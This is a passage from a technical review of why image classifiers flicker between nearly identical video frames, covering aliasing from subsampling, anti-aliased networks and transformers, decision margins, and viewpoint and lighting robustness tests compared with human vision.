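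Some researchers now add corruptions to video itself. Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, tested models that process whole clips on corruptions including faults such as lost data packets. They found that training on noise made those models less robust. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Test-Time Video-Text Retrieval*, tested models that match videos with written descriptions, using 12 kinds of change at five strengths. Their blur follows the movement between frames, so fast-moving parts of the picture blur more.

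For noise and similar changes, Zhang and colleagues apply the same pattern to every frame of a video, an approach that is also useful for testing image classifiers. If a tester instead generated new noise for each frame, the noise alone could change a classifier's answers, and the result would overstate the flicker caused by the scene. With the same noise on the anchor and its neighbours, differences in the classifier's answers come mainly from the footage. The tester could then check whether poor image quality makes a classifier more sensitive to ordinary movement, which neither altered photographs nor clean video can show alone.

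A tester who has only a little video could adapt the overlap score to check a substitute directly. They would train one copy of a network on the synthetic change and another on neighbouring frames from separate videos, then measure how much each gains on both tests compared with an untouched copy. If training on the synthetic change brings only a small part of the video-test gain that training on neighbouring frames brings, and the reverse holds for the synthetic test, the two tests measure different abilities. Because all the copies come from one network, differences in design can't cause the result. The tester would still have to check that neither kind of training had simply changed ordinary accuracy, and the method works only if training on neighbouring frames produces a gain.

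## Why nearly identical frames get different answers

An object that moves slightly between two frames lands on different pixels. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can change the answer of a convolutional network, the type that includes AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, even though it looks for the same small patterns at every position in the image. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the networks most robust to small shifts were also the most consistent across neighbouring frames, so the cause of this sensitivity probably also explains some of the changes in answer between frames.

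### Moving an image by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss tested six networks on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, using four ways to make a pair of images that differ by one pixel:

- They cut a random square from the photograph, then moved the square one pixel diagonally.
- They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels, and moved it by one pixel.
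- They did the same but filled the background with colours blended from the photograph.
- They left the shrunken photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

The table gives the share of images whose top answer changed, for the first two methods and five of the networks, which came from the Keras and PyTorch packages.

| Network | Moved crop | Moved on black background |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Keras | 5% | 11% |
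| VGG-16, PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50, Keras | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121, PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

Azulay and Weiss did not search, as an attacker would, for a shift that would fool the network. But their headline figure, that networks changed their answer up to 30% of the time, applies to shrunken images in a large frame. With ordinary crops, four of these five networks changed their answer about 5% to 7% of the time.

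### Why skipping positions matters

Suppose one detector in a network outputs 1 when a squirrel's ear is exactly at its centre, and 0 otherwise. The network applies this detector at every pixel, then sums the outputs across the image, which is called global pooling. If the ear moves from pixel 6 to pixel 7, the 1 moves too, but the sum is still 1. Shifts would not affect a network that worked like this throughout, except through changes at the image's edges.

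Most networks save computation by skipping positions, which is called subsampling. With a stride of two, the network applies the detector only at even pixels. When the ear is at pixel 6, the detector responds and the sum is 1. When the ear moves to pixel 7, no detector is centred on it and the sum is 0, so the later layers get no signal that an ear is present.

Strides in successive layers multiply. Azulay and Weiss put the combined factor for Inception-ResNet-V2 at 60, so its last layer is guaranteed to give matching responses only if the image moves by a multiple of 60 pixels in each direction, which is true of one shift in 3,600. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) shows the pattern on handwritten digits, where accuracy peaks when the shift is a multiple of the stride and dips in between.

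The problem also gets worse in the later layers of a network. When Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on the output of intermediate layers, a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for later ones.

### When subsampling is harmless

A detector that also responds when the ear is slightly off-centre produces smoother responses. If they are smooth enough, the network can skip positions without losing information. The Shannon-Nyquist sampling theorem requires the sampling frequency to be at least twice the highest frequency in the responses, so with a stride of two, the finest ripple must be at least four pixels long. Finer detail turns into a false, coarser pattern, an effect called aliasing.

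When the condition holds, the response r at any position x follows from the responses at the positions xᵢ that the network kept:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

B is a fixed set of weights for filling in the gaps. Adding up both sides over every position gives

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

The inner sum is the same number, K, for every kept position, because the weights have the same shape around each one. Shifting the image moves the responses without altering them, so the total on the left stays the same. The pooled sum on the right is that total divided by K, so it also stays the same.

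Azulay and Weiss extend the result to images whose parts move by different amounts, as long as everything a detector responds to stays within one moving part. So pooling could in principle also make a classifier insensitive to some small changes in posture.

### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before subsampling it. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) added this step to existing networks. Max-pooling, a common layer, takes the largest value in each small window and moves the window two positions at a time. Zhang moves it one position at a time, blurs the result, and then discards every second value.

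His example is a row of pixels, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1:

| | Original row | Row shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary max-pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1 (sum 2) | 1, 1, 1, 1 (sum 4) |
| With blurring | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 (sum 3) | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 (sum 3) |

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 without blur gave the same answer for two random shifts of a photograph 89.2% of the time. The strongest blur raised this agreement rate to 91.3% and accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. Doubling the number of layers instead raised the agreement rate by only 0.6 points.

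About nine in ten of the inconsistent answers with the ordinary network's rate of 10.8% would have had to disappear to bring it near 1%; blurring removed only a fifth. Azulay and Weiss explain why with a second example. They start with a single 1 in a row of zeros, in two positions one pixel apart, and blur it:

| Step | First position | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 |
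| Keep every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 (sum 8) | 1, 6, 1, 0 (sum 8) |
| Set values up to 5 to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 (sum 0) | 0, 6, 0, 0 (sum 6) |

The blur makes the sums equal, but the cut-off at 5 then makes them differ again. Networks apply these cut-offs throughout and can't represent anything complicated without them. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on shrunken images, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time.

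Azulay and Weiss trained a network without any subsampling on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, and shifting an image never changed the network's answer. It was about as accurate as a similar network with subsampling, at roughly 80%, but leaving out subsampling requires too much computation to be practical for larger images.

### Why training doesn't solve the problem

Developers usually train networks on random crops of each photograph, a form of augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). The crops show the same object in different positions, but training only optimizes the network's accuracy on the training images. The network can therefore become insensitive to shifts of those images and similar ones without learning a general rule that position doesn't matter.

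This limitation matters because photographers tend to frame a given subject in similar ways. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all were close-ups with the dog's face in the centre. A network trained on these pictures therefore has few examples of a small terrier in a corner to learn from.

Two experiments support this explanation. A one-pixel change altered the answer about 10% of the time when the embedded photograph nearly filled the frame, compared with about 30% for modern networks when the photograph was only 100 pixels wide. Azulay and Weiss then scored each of 1,000 ordinary crops by its similarity to the ten training images most like it. The answer almost never changed for the crops with the highest similarity, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for those with the lowest, even though training had used the same cropping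 method.

Another possible explanation for the second result is that unusual images are also harder, and a network is likely to be less sure of its answers on them. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence also predicted how sensitive other networks were, but apparently less well than typicality did.

This bias probably affects video frames more than photographs. Nobody composes each frame, and YouTube-BoundingBoxes was designed to favour little-watched amateur videos, in which a squirrel may well be small and off-centre.

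### Are newer networks worse?

Azulay and Weiss reported that modern networks were more sensitive to shifts than older ones. In the Keras results above, ResNet-50's answer changed more than twice as often as that of the older VGG-16. But the rates for the PyTorch versions of the two networks hardly differ, so part of the contrast may come from how the networks in each package were prepared.

Gu and colleagues found the opposite, that more accurate networks were steadier under shifts. They moved the crop within the photograph, which leaves no empty border. They attribute the earlier result to the embedding procedure, which creates images very unlike the training images. Azulay and Weiss's own experiment with different embedding sizes supports this explanation.

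Later measurements support Gu and colleagues for normally framed images. In Zhang's tests, AlexNet gave the same answer for two shifts of a photograph 78.2% of the time, VGG-16 88.5% and ResNet-101 89.8%. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) examined hundreds of networks by calculating how fast the output changes as the image starts to move. Larger and more accurate networks tended to be less sensitive, whatever their design. But these results don't refute Azulay and Weiss's finding that networks handle unfamiliar framing badly.

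In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested more recent networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by moving the crop to mimic a slight turn of the camera. They used only photographs in which the object stayed fully in view. The table gives the share of photographs whose predicted label changed.

| Network | One random one-pixel shift | Worst one-pixel shift | Worst shift of up to nine pixels |
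|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 14% | 30% |
| ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network | 3.9% | 10% | 25% |
| ConvNeXt-L, a larger version | 2.1% | 6% | 14% |
| DINOv2, a transformer | 2.4% | 7% | 16% |
| Alias-free version of ConvNeXt-T | 1.0% | 3% | 12% |

Their abstract reports the far more alarming result that shifting an image by one pixel significantly changes the network's representation of it in about 40% of cases. They used this representation to find the most similar of 1,300 other images of the same class, then counted how often some one-pixel shift led to a different match. Two candidates may be almost equally similar to the original, so a tiny change can alter which one is closest. The 40% figure is relevant to image search, but the table is a better guide to how often labels flicker.

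The last column suggests that shifts alone could cause a substantial part of the drop on video frames. For 30% of photographs, at least one shift of up to nine pixels changes ResNet-50's label, and the model's accuracy drops by 15 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers hundreds of possible shifts and includes switches between closely related labels.

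### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has a similar problem in its first step, which typically cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, point out that this is equivalent to a convolution with a stride equal to the patch width. Moving the squirrel by one pixel changes the content of every patch it touches. Many transformers also attach a position code to each patch, so even a shift by a whole patch can alter the result.

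Researchers disagree about whether this makes transformers worse. *Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks* (2022) compared several designs and found that convolutional ones were steadier under shifts, while a transformer that relates every patch to every other was the least steady. *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) found the two types about equally robust to shifts of up to 16 pixels, but it measured overall accuracy, which can hide changes in individual answers. Gruver and colleagues found that transformers can be less sensitive than convolutional networks after training, although cutting the image into patches was still the transformers' largest source of error. In Shifman and Weiss's tests, DINOv2 was about as steady as ConvNeXt-L. Training and size therefore seem to matter at least as much as the type of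 network.

Several teams have redesigned transformers to remove this sensitivity to small shifts. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, 2023) reports that shifts of a few pixels cut the accuracy of one transformer, Twins, from 80.57% to 62.40%. Ding's method uses the image's content to choose which positions to keep, so the choice moves with the image. This method and the one in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) reach 100% consistency. However, Michaeli and Soudry note that the guarantee covers only whole-pixel shifts in which pixels pushed off one side reappear on the other. In a video, new scenery enters instead, and objects rarely move by a whole number of pixels.

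Michaeli and Soudry rebuilt the transformer XCiT-Small to handle shifts of a fraction of a pixel. They filtered out fine detail before each subsampling step and around each cut-off, and used a form of attention (the step that relates patches to one another) that shifts don't disturb.

| | Accuracy | Same answer after a whole-pixel shift | Same answer after a half-pixel shift | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
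| Ordinary XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| With content-based choice of positions | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free version | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

These shifts also wrap around, but the alias-free version did better than the others on more realistic shifts too. The main obstacle is that training takes seven times as long.

Shifman and Weiss offer a remedy that needs no retraining. Their software scores every possible smaller crop of an image with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. After a small shift, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives the same pixels. With DINOv2, some one-pixel shift could change the label for 7% of images without this method and about 1% with it, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. The method may work less well on video, where movement and compression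 alter the pixels and could change which crop scores highest.

Chat models that accept images are also sensitive to shifts. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) moved images sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, in eight different ways. On a set of deliberately tricky questions, at least one shift changed the answer for 11% to 24% of images, depending on the model (19% for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now several generations old). Any single shift changed only 4% to 8% of answers.

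### Closeness to a decision boundary

Aliasing explains why a network's scores change when the image shifts. Whether the label changes also depends on the margin, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. When the margin is small, the image is close to a decision boundary, where the predicted label changes.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a simple relation between the two. For the label to change, some other class must gain at least the whole margin on the current winner. The difference between any two of the score changes is at most √2 times the length of the full list of changes, treated as a vector. A change of label therefore requires

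margin ≤ √2 × ‖change in scores‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose "squirrel" scores 5.0 and "rabbit" 4.6, a margin of 0.4. If the next frame lowers the first by 0.25 and raises the second by 0.25, the label changes, since rabbit now leads by 4.85 to 4.75. The right-hand side is 0.5, which exceeds the margin as required. With a margin of 3, no change in scores shorter than about 2.1 could alter the label.

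So two networks whose scores change by the same amount between frames can change their answers at very different rates. If accurate networks tend to have larger margins, this may partly explain why they look steadier.

It is less clear how often flicker comes from near-ties. Rosenfeld and colleagues write that the instability they found comes from large changes in probability rather than small ones near the boundary, but they base this on one example, a picture of butterflies. Azulay and Weiss average the change in probability over all their images, so their average doesn't show how large the change was in images whose label changed. A tester can find out for a particular network by recording the margin on each anchor and the change in scores on each neighbour.

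A tester could use the same measurements to identify likely flicker without labels. Kalita and Singh measure the right-hand side of the inequality on a set of unlabelled images under six mild alterations, and find a threshold that it rarely exceeds. A new image whose margin is above the threshold is unlikely to get a different label under those alterations. A tester could instead set the threshold using pairs of neighbouring frames, with one anchor from each video, but that threshold would hold only for similar footage.

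### Changes that aliasing can't explain

When a squirrel turns its head, one ear disappears and the other side of its face comes into view. Even a network that ignored position would receive different evidence. The same is true when a branch passes in front of the animal, when a moving camera uncovers new background, or when motion blur removes the fur's texture. A passing cloud changes the brightness of the pixels even if nothing in the frame moves.

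On ImageNet-P, which consists of sequences of slightly altered photographs, Zhang's strongest blur reduced ResNet-50's label changes by 22% when the photograph slid sideways and by 17% when it rotated. But label changes became slightly more frequent when the brightness changed, rising from 3.03% to 3.15% of frames.

Running Michaeli and Soudry's two versions of XCiT-Small on the same frame sets would give a rough estimate of how much aliasing contributes to the drop in accuracy on real video. The two versions are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, so a smaller drop for the alias-free version would be hard to attribute to better recognition. Any remaining drop would come mostly from changes in pose, lighting, blur and the rest of the scene.

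## Measuring viewpoint and lighting separately

Shankar and colleagues' reviewed frame sets cover only about 0.3 seconds on either side of the anchor frame and exclude large changes in position, background or blur. In 0.3 seconds, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 0.42 metres, which changes their viewing angle on a squirrel three metres to one side by about 8 degrees. Walking around the squirrel from its front to its side would take more than three seconds. Daylight usually changes even more slowly. High pm-10 accuracy is therefore little evidence that a classifier will recognise the squirrel from behind or at dusk.

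The frame sets also mix several changes, such as the animal turning slightly, camera shake and blur. To separate them, a tester can leave longer gaps between frames, sort pairs of frames by what changed, or use footage in which only one thing changes.

### Longer gaps

YouTube-BoundingBoxes is well suited to longer gaps because it has one labelled frame per second. A tester could pair each anchor with the labelled frames 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds later and calculate conditional accuracy at each gap. Using only anchors with a labelled frame at every gap would restrict the test to videos in which the object stays in view, but the tester could then compare the gaps on the same videos.

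A fall in conditional accuracy at the longer gaps wouldn't show which changes caused it, since after eight seconds the animal, the camera and the light may all have changed.

Shankar and colleagues' reviewers marked each dissimilar frame with a reason, which could be "motion", "background", "blur" or "other". Lighting had no category, so reviewers who rejected a pair for a change of light would have had to mark it "other". By the estimate used earlier, only about 1,600 of the rejected pairs have a usable anchor.

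### Sorting pairs by what changed

Software can measure the changes in frame pairs that nobody has tagged. It measures camera motion by finding matching points in the backgrounds of the two frames and calculating how far they moved. It measures changes in brightness by comparing the average brightness of the object's pixels, and changes in blur by comparing the sharpness of the object's edges. The brightness and blur measurements need a box around the object, or a change in the background could affect them.

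When a camera turns on a tripod, a squirrel moves across the frame without showing another side, while a camera that circles the squirrel can keep it centred and still show its back. To measure the change in viewpoint, the tester therefore has to know where the camera was relative to the object, either from a depth camera or from software that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions. Lighting can also change without changing the brightness of the pixels. If a phone lengthens its exposure as the light fades, the pixels may stay equally bright while noise and blur increase.

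Different changes often occur together, so sorting pairs by one change at a time can be misleading. The following table illustrates this with invented numbers. It covers 1,000 pairs in which the classifier labelled the anchor correctly, and each cell gives the number of neighbours it mislabelled.

| | Little change in blur | Large change in blur |
|---|---|---|
| Little camera motion | 12 of 600 (2%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
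| Much camera motion | 6 of 150 (4%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

A moving camera usually blurs the picture, so a tester who ignores blur can overestimate the effect of motion. The error rate is 2.6% with little motion (17 of 650 pairs) and 8.6% with much motion (30 of 350), a difference of 6 points. Among pairs with a similar change in blur, motion adds only 2 points. A large change in blur adds 8 points at either level of motion, so a steadier camera would help this classifier mainly by keeping the picture sharp.

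This conclusion depends most on the smallest group, pairs with little motion but a large change in blur. If 5 of its 50 pairs are errors, the error rate is 10%, with a margin of about 8 points either way, and the margin is wider if several pairs come from one video. Sorting by brightness as well would divide the pairs into eight groups, some probably almost empty. The tester may need to search the footage for rare combinations instead of choosing anchors at random, but then the results can't be used to estimate how often each change occurs.

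Another approach is to undo one change and test the frame again. If a classifier fails on a darker neighbour, the tester can brighten that frame to match the anchor and see whether the classifier then gets it right. Almost any edit can change the answer when the decision is close, so the tester should also try an unrelated edit, such as moving the picture by one pixel, and count how often that restores the right answer. This approach works for brightness and position, but not for changes that no simple edit can reverse, such as a squirrel turning its head.

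### Footage in which one thing changes

Some researchers have controlled the changes during filming. For *OpenLORIS-Object* (She, Feng and colleagues, 2019), robots with depth cameras filmed 121 household objects from 40 categories in homes, offices and shopping malls. Each video lasts 17 to 25 seconds at 30 frames a second. The team varied four factors at three levels each:

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
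|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Strong | Normal | Weak |
| Share of the object hidden | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Object's size in pixels | Over 200 × 200 | 30 × 30 to 200 × 200 | Under 30 × 30 |
| Clutter around the object | Simple | Normal | Complex |

When one factor varies, the other three stay at level 1. A tester can therefore run an unchanged classifier on the strong-light and weak-light videos of the same mug and attribute most of the difference in its results to the light. The robots filmed each object again at each level, so the views don't match frame for frame.

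She and colleagues instead used the collection to compare nine methods of training a network on data that arrives in stages. Lighting was the hardest of the four factors. Accuracy on stages the networks had not yet trained on was only about 40% to 50% across all methods and factors.

These results don't isolate the effect of light. There were nine training stages, three at each light level with different views of the objects. That gives 36 combinations of an earlier training stage and a later test stage, and in nine of them only the views differ. The paper averages over all 36, so part of the difficulty it attributes to light comes from new viewpoints. Accuracy at each light level would be more useful for choosing a classifier than this average.

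iCubWorld Transformations, which Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues (2017) present in *Are we done with object recognition?*, offers a finer division of movement. A person held up 200 objects, ten from each of 20 categories, in front of a humanoid robot called iCub. The robot recorded five videos of each object:

- The person turned the object like a steering wheel, so the same side stayed in view.
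- The person turned it in other directions, showing new sides.
- The person moved it towards the robot and away again.
- The person carried it around the robot, which followed it with its cameras, so mainly the background changed.
- The person moved it freely, combining all these changes.

The first four videos have about 150 frames each and the fifth has about 300, all at 8 frames a second. The team recorded all the videos again on a second day, for a total of about 360,000 frames from each of the robot's two cameras. Eleven of the categories have a counterpart among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a tester could run a classifier already trained on ImageNet on 110 of the objects.

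The second video measures the effect of a new viewpoint better than almost any casual footage. If a classifier's answers changed often there but rarely in the first and fourth videos, the newly visible sides of the object would be the likely cause. Because the frame rate is so low, the tester should include only two frames on either side of the anchor to cover the same third of a second as in earlier tests.

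Lighting is less well controlled, because Pasquale and colleagues left it to vary with the time of day. It is nearly constant across an object's five videos from one day but may differ on the second day. A comparison between days also includes differences in how the person held the object. The collection is therefore better for studying viewpoint than lighting, while *OpenLORIS-Object* is better for lighting. She and colleagues compare *OpenLORIS-Object* with CORe50, a collection of 50 household objects. CORe50 shows objects in the operator's hand from roughly the operator's point of view, so its footage is closer to that of smart glasses than that of a robot.

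### Photographs and computer-made images

Controlled footage contains few objects, because filming takes time. ObjectNet has more variety because people photographed things in their own homes. They followed instructions on how to turn each object, which room to use as a background and where to hold the camera. The collection has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, and networks scored 40 to 45 points lower on it than on earlier benchmarks.

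The objects and rooms in ObjectNet are real, but rotation, background and camera position all vary from one photograph to the next, so the overall loss in accuracy combines the effects of all three. ObjectNet also has no control for lighting. Shankar and colleagues suggest using near-duplicates from photo-sharing sites, which show the same scene at different times, from different viewpoints or through different cameras. These photographs would be natural and plentiful, but nobody would have recorded what changed between them.

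Computer-made images offer the opposite trade-off. For *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022), Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues placed 3D models of objects from 54 categories on photographic backgrounds to make about 7 million images. They could turn a chair, for example, without changing anything else in the image. They taught eleven networks the categories using objects in a standard setting, either training only a final layer or fine-tuning the whole network. The table gives the average loss of accuracy on new objects when one factor changed.

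| Factor changed | Final layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Pose (how the object is turned) | 42.0 points | 50.0 points |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Size | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Position | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Colour of the light | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Changing an object's pose reduced accuracy 16 to 20 times as much as changing the colour of the light. This is good evidence that turning an object causes many errors. But the comparison depends on how far each factor varied, and there is no natural way to match degrees of rotation with a shift from white to orange light. Changing the colour also leaves out most of what makes lighting difficult, such as darkness, glare and moving shadows, so the table is only weak evidence that lighting causes few errors.

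Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning the whole network made robustness worse. For pose, the drop in accuracy grew from 42 to 50 points, but accuracy in the standard setting also rose, from 72.3% to 82.7%. Subtracting the drops shows that the fully fine-tuned networks were slightly better at recognising turned objects, with 32.7% accuracy compared with 30.2% when only a final layer was trained. The same problem with comparing drops arose earlier for video frames.

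This control makes the images less realistic. A chair pasted onto a photograph of the sky doesn't cast the right shadow, and the artificial look may affect some networks. A complete 3D scene avoids part of this problem. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues, 2026) uses images from a virtual house in which a camera follows a path of 102,197 steps. At every step, software produced one image under standard lighting and nine under other realistic lighting. The paper uses these images for training, but a test with the same design could measure the effect of viewpoint by comparing successive steps under the same lighting, and the effect of lighting by comparing the ten images from one step.

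### Unusual viewpoints and human vision

A classifier's failure on an unusual view is less interesting if people fail too. *Not all Views are Created Equal*, a study of nine widely used vision models, gives the example of a painting seen from an angle that hides its structure. Such a picture may not show enough to identify the object. For neighbouring frames, reviewers solved this problem by removing pairs that looked different. A viewpoint test includes large differences on purpose, so it needs to compare the classifier's answers with people's.

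In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people and models on computer-made images of 51 kinds of object on a plain background. People and models chose between two names for each object, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Upright | Turned to an unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
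| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

With unlimited time, people had no difficulty with the unusual poses, while the image classifiers lost more than 30 points. The test was somewhat unfair to the classifiers because the researchers picked the poses with the help of NoisyStudent, the network that did unusually well on neighbouring video frames, and included 45 images that it had misclassified. On the 51 unusual poses that NoisyStudent got right, the five classifiers still scored only 80.0%, compared with nearly 100% for people.

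Ollikka and colleagues cite earlier work in which NoisyStudent misclassified 14.5% of randomly chosen poses, and for 45 of their 51 objects they found at least one pose that it misclassified. Stable predictions over a third of a second of video evidently don't make a network reliable from every viewpoint.

The multimodal chat models in the table are now several generations old, and the best of them had already almost matched people, so their scores shouldn't be used to judge current models. Among these models, accuracy on upright objects was a poor guide to accuracy on turned ones. Three models that scored 94% or more on upright objects ranged from 62.5% to 97.7% when the objects were turned.

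Viewing time changed people's accuracy on rotated objects by 29 percentage points. People who saw an image for only 40 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, did about as well as the classifiers but made different mistakes. The classifiers tended to rely on details, for instance mistaking a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its legs, while people with so little time relied more on overall shape.

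Anyone reporting a human score should therefore say how long people viewed the images. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that people's scores on questions about pictures differed by up to 24 points between viewing conditions, and that whether a model beat people could depend on the conditions. About half of the 101 benchmark reports they audited gave no human score, and very few described how people had viewed the images.

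### Viewpoint tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent viewpoint tests mostly measure whether a model can match a shape or scene across different views, rather than whether it can name what it sees. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026), people saw two pictures of one object from different angles and a third picture of another object, and picked the odd one out. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, people scored 78.9% and DINOv2-Large, an encoder trained on separate images, scored 28.5%. VGGT, a network trained to work out depth and camera position from several views of a scene, scored 83.0%. The difference between VGGT and people was small enough to be due to chance.

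VGGT uses DINOv2-Large as its first stage, so DINOv2's output must contain much of the information that the task requires. The 28.5% comes from measuring how similar the outputs for two pictures are. A classifier trained on top of DINOv2 might extract more of this information, and a low score on this test doesn't show that such a classifier would misname a turned chair.

*GIQ* (2025) tested whether people and image encoders could tell if a computer-made image and a real photograph showed the same flat-faced solid shape. People scored 97.6% on easy pairs but only 68.1% on hard ones, where the shapes were very similar. With a small network trained on their outputs, the encoders SigLIP and DINOv2 reached 69% and 67% on hard pairs, while most others scored about 60% or less. The two best encoders did about as well as the average participant, although the best participants scored 90%.

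Whole scenes seem to be harder than single objects. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested 16 multimodal models on recognising an arrangement of objects from a new viewpoint. On four of the test's five display styles, the models were right 25.5% of the time, about chance for a choice among four pictures. On the fifth, which showed shapes without colours, they scored 12.9%. The human participant did far better on all five. Naming one object requires much less, so a chat model could fail on layouts and still recognise a mug from any side.

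Together these tests suggest that the gap between people and models depends heavily on the task. Some models match people on single shapes, but layouts remain difficult for a wide range of models. Ollikka and colleagues' results are the most relevant to the narrower task of naming an object seen from an unusual angle. Their test has only 147 images, so repeating it with current models would take little effort.

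### Real lamps and real cameras

Lighting tests with a real camera are rarer. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a set of photographs of 2,000 ImageNet pictures displayed on a screen, taken with the room lights on or off. Because a screen produces its own light, the room lights had limited influence. For *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), Baek, Han and colleagues therefore photographed 1,000 printed pictures under six combinations of light from the left and right. They photographed each picture under each combination five times with automatic exposure and 27 times with different manual settings, for a total of 192,000 photographs.

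The table compares accuracy on the original pictures with accuracy on the photographs of the prints, averaged over the six lights. For the last column, software selected the manual shot for which the model's confidence was highest, without using the right answer.

| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Most confident manual shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 17.6% | 43.3% |
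| OpenCLIP, larger version | 94.9% | 45.5% | 74.4% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 94.7% | 62.8% | 82.9% |
| Average of 12 models | 90.7% | 34.2% | 59.8% |

Most of these large losses don't come from switching between lights. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports results for each light separately. With automatic exposure, a CLIP model scored between 34.9% and 39.4% depending on the light, compared with 87.6% on the original pictures. Changing the light moved its accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while printing the pictures and photographing them with automatic exposure lowered it by about 50.

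Choosing the manual shot with the most confident prediction raised the same model's average accuracy from 37.7% to 61.1%. The difference between the best and worst light was still 4.5 points. The camera's settings therefore had a much larger effect than the choice among these six lights, and a researcher who doesn't record exposure in a video test could easily blame the lighting for an error caused by the camera's settings. Im and colleagues also added digital changes of brightness and colour to several methods that adapt a model during use, and found no benefit. They argue that software can't recover detail the camera never captured, which also limits the method described above for undoing a brightness change.

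Similar averages could hide many changed answers, as with harmful flips and corrections on video frames. A tester can check this with Baek and colleagues' five automatic shots by counting how often the model's answers differ between two shots of a picture under the same light, then between two shots under different lights. If the answers differ 8% of the time under either light alone and 14% of the time across the two, the light accounts for 6 percentage points, by the formula used earlier for chat models.

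The prints also can't reproduce how light changes the edges visible on a real object. Moving a lamp changes how bright a sheet of paper looks, but it doesn't move the shadow of a squirrel's ear across its face, because the shadow is part of the print. On a real object, a change in lighting creates some edges and hides others. *OpenLORIS-Object* includes real objects under different lights, but it has far fewer objects, and its published results don't separate the effects of lighting and viewpoint.

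### The gap in research on lighting

Researchers have studied viewpoint more thoroughly than lighting, especially when comparing models with people. Several viewpoint tests report both human and model accuracy on the same images. For lighting, Baek and colleagues compare human and machine vision only through examples. In these, a network was more accurate on some photographs that looked too dark or too bright to people than on well-exposed ones. Someone choosing frames by eye for a lighting test could therefore discard the frames on which a network does best.

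Multimodal models have received even less attention. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) describes their robustness to real changes in lighting as largely unexplored. It uses software to search for simulated lighting that makes a model fail, which can show that such lighting exists but not how often it would occur in practice. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) tests such models by varying an object's position, size, orientation and surroundings, but not its lighting.

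Testing viewpoint and lighting separately would still not be enough if each makes the other's effect worse. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) hints that they might. Encoders that had to outline objects from very different angles usually recovered the overall shape but tended to miss parts of the edge in dim areas or where one part of the object hid another.

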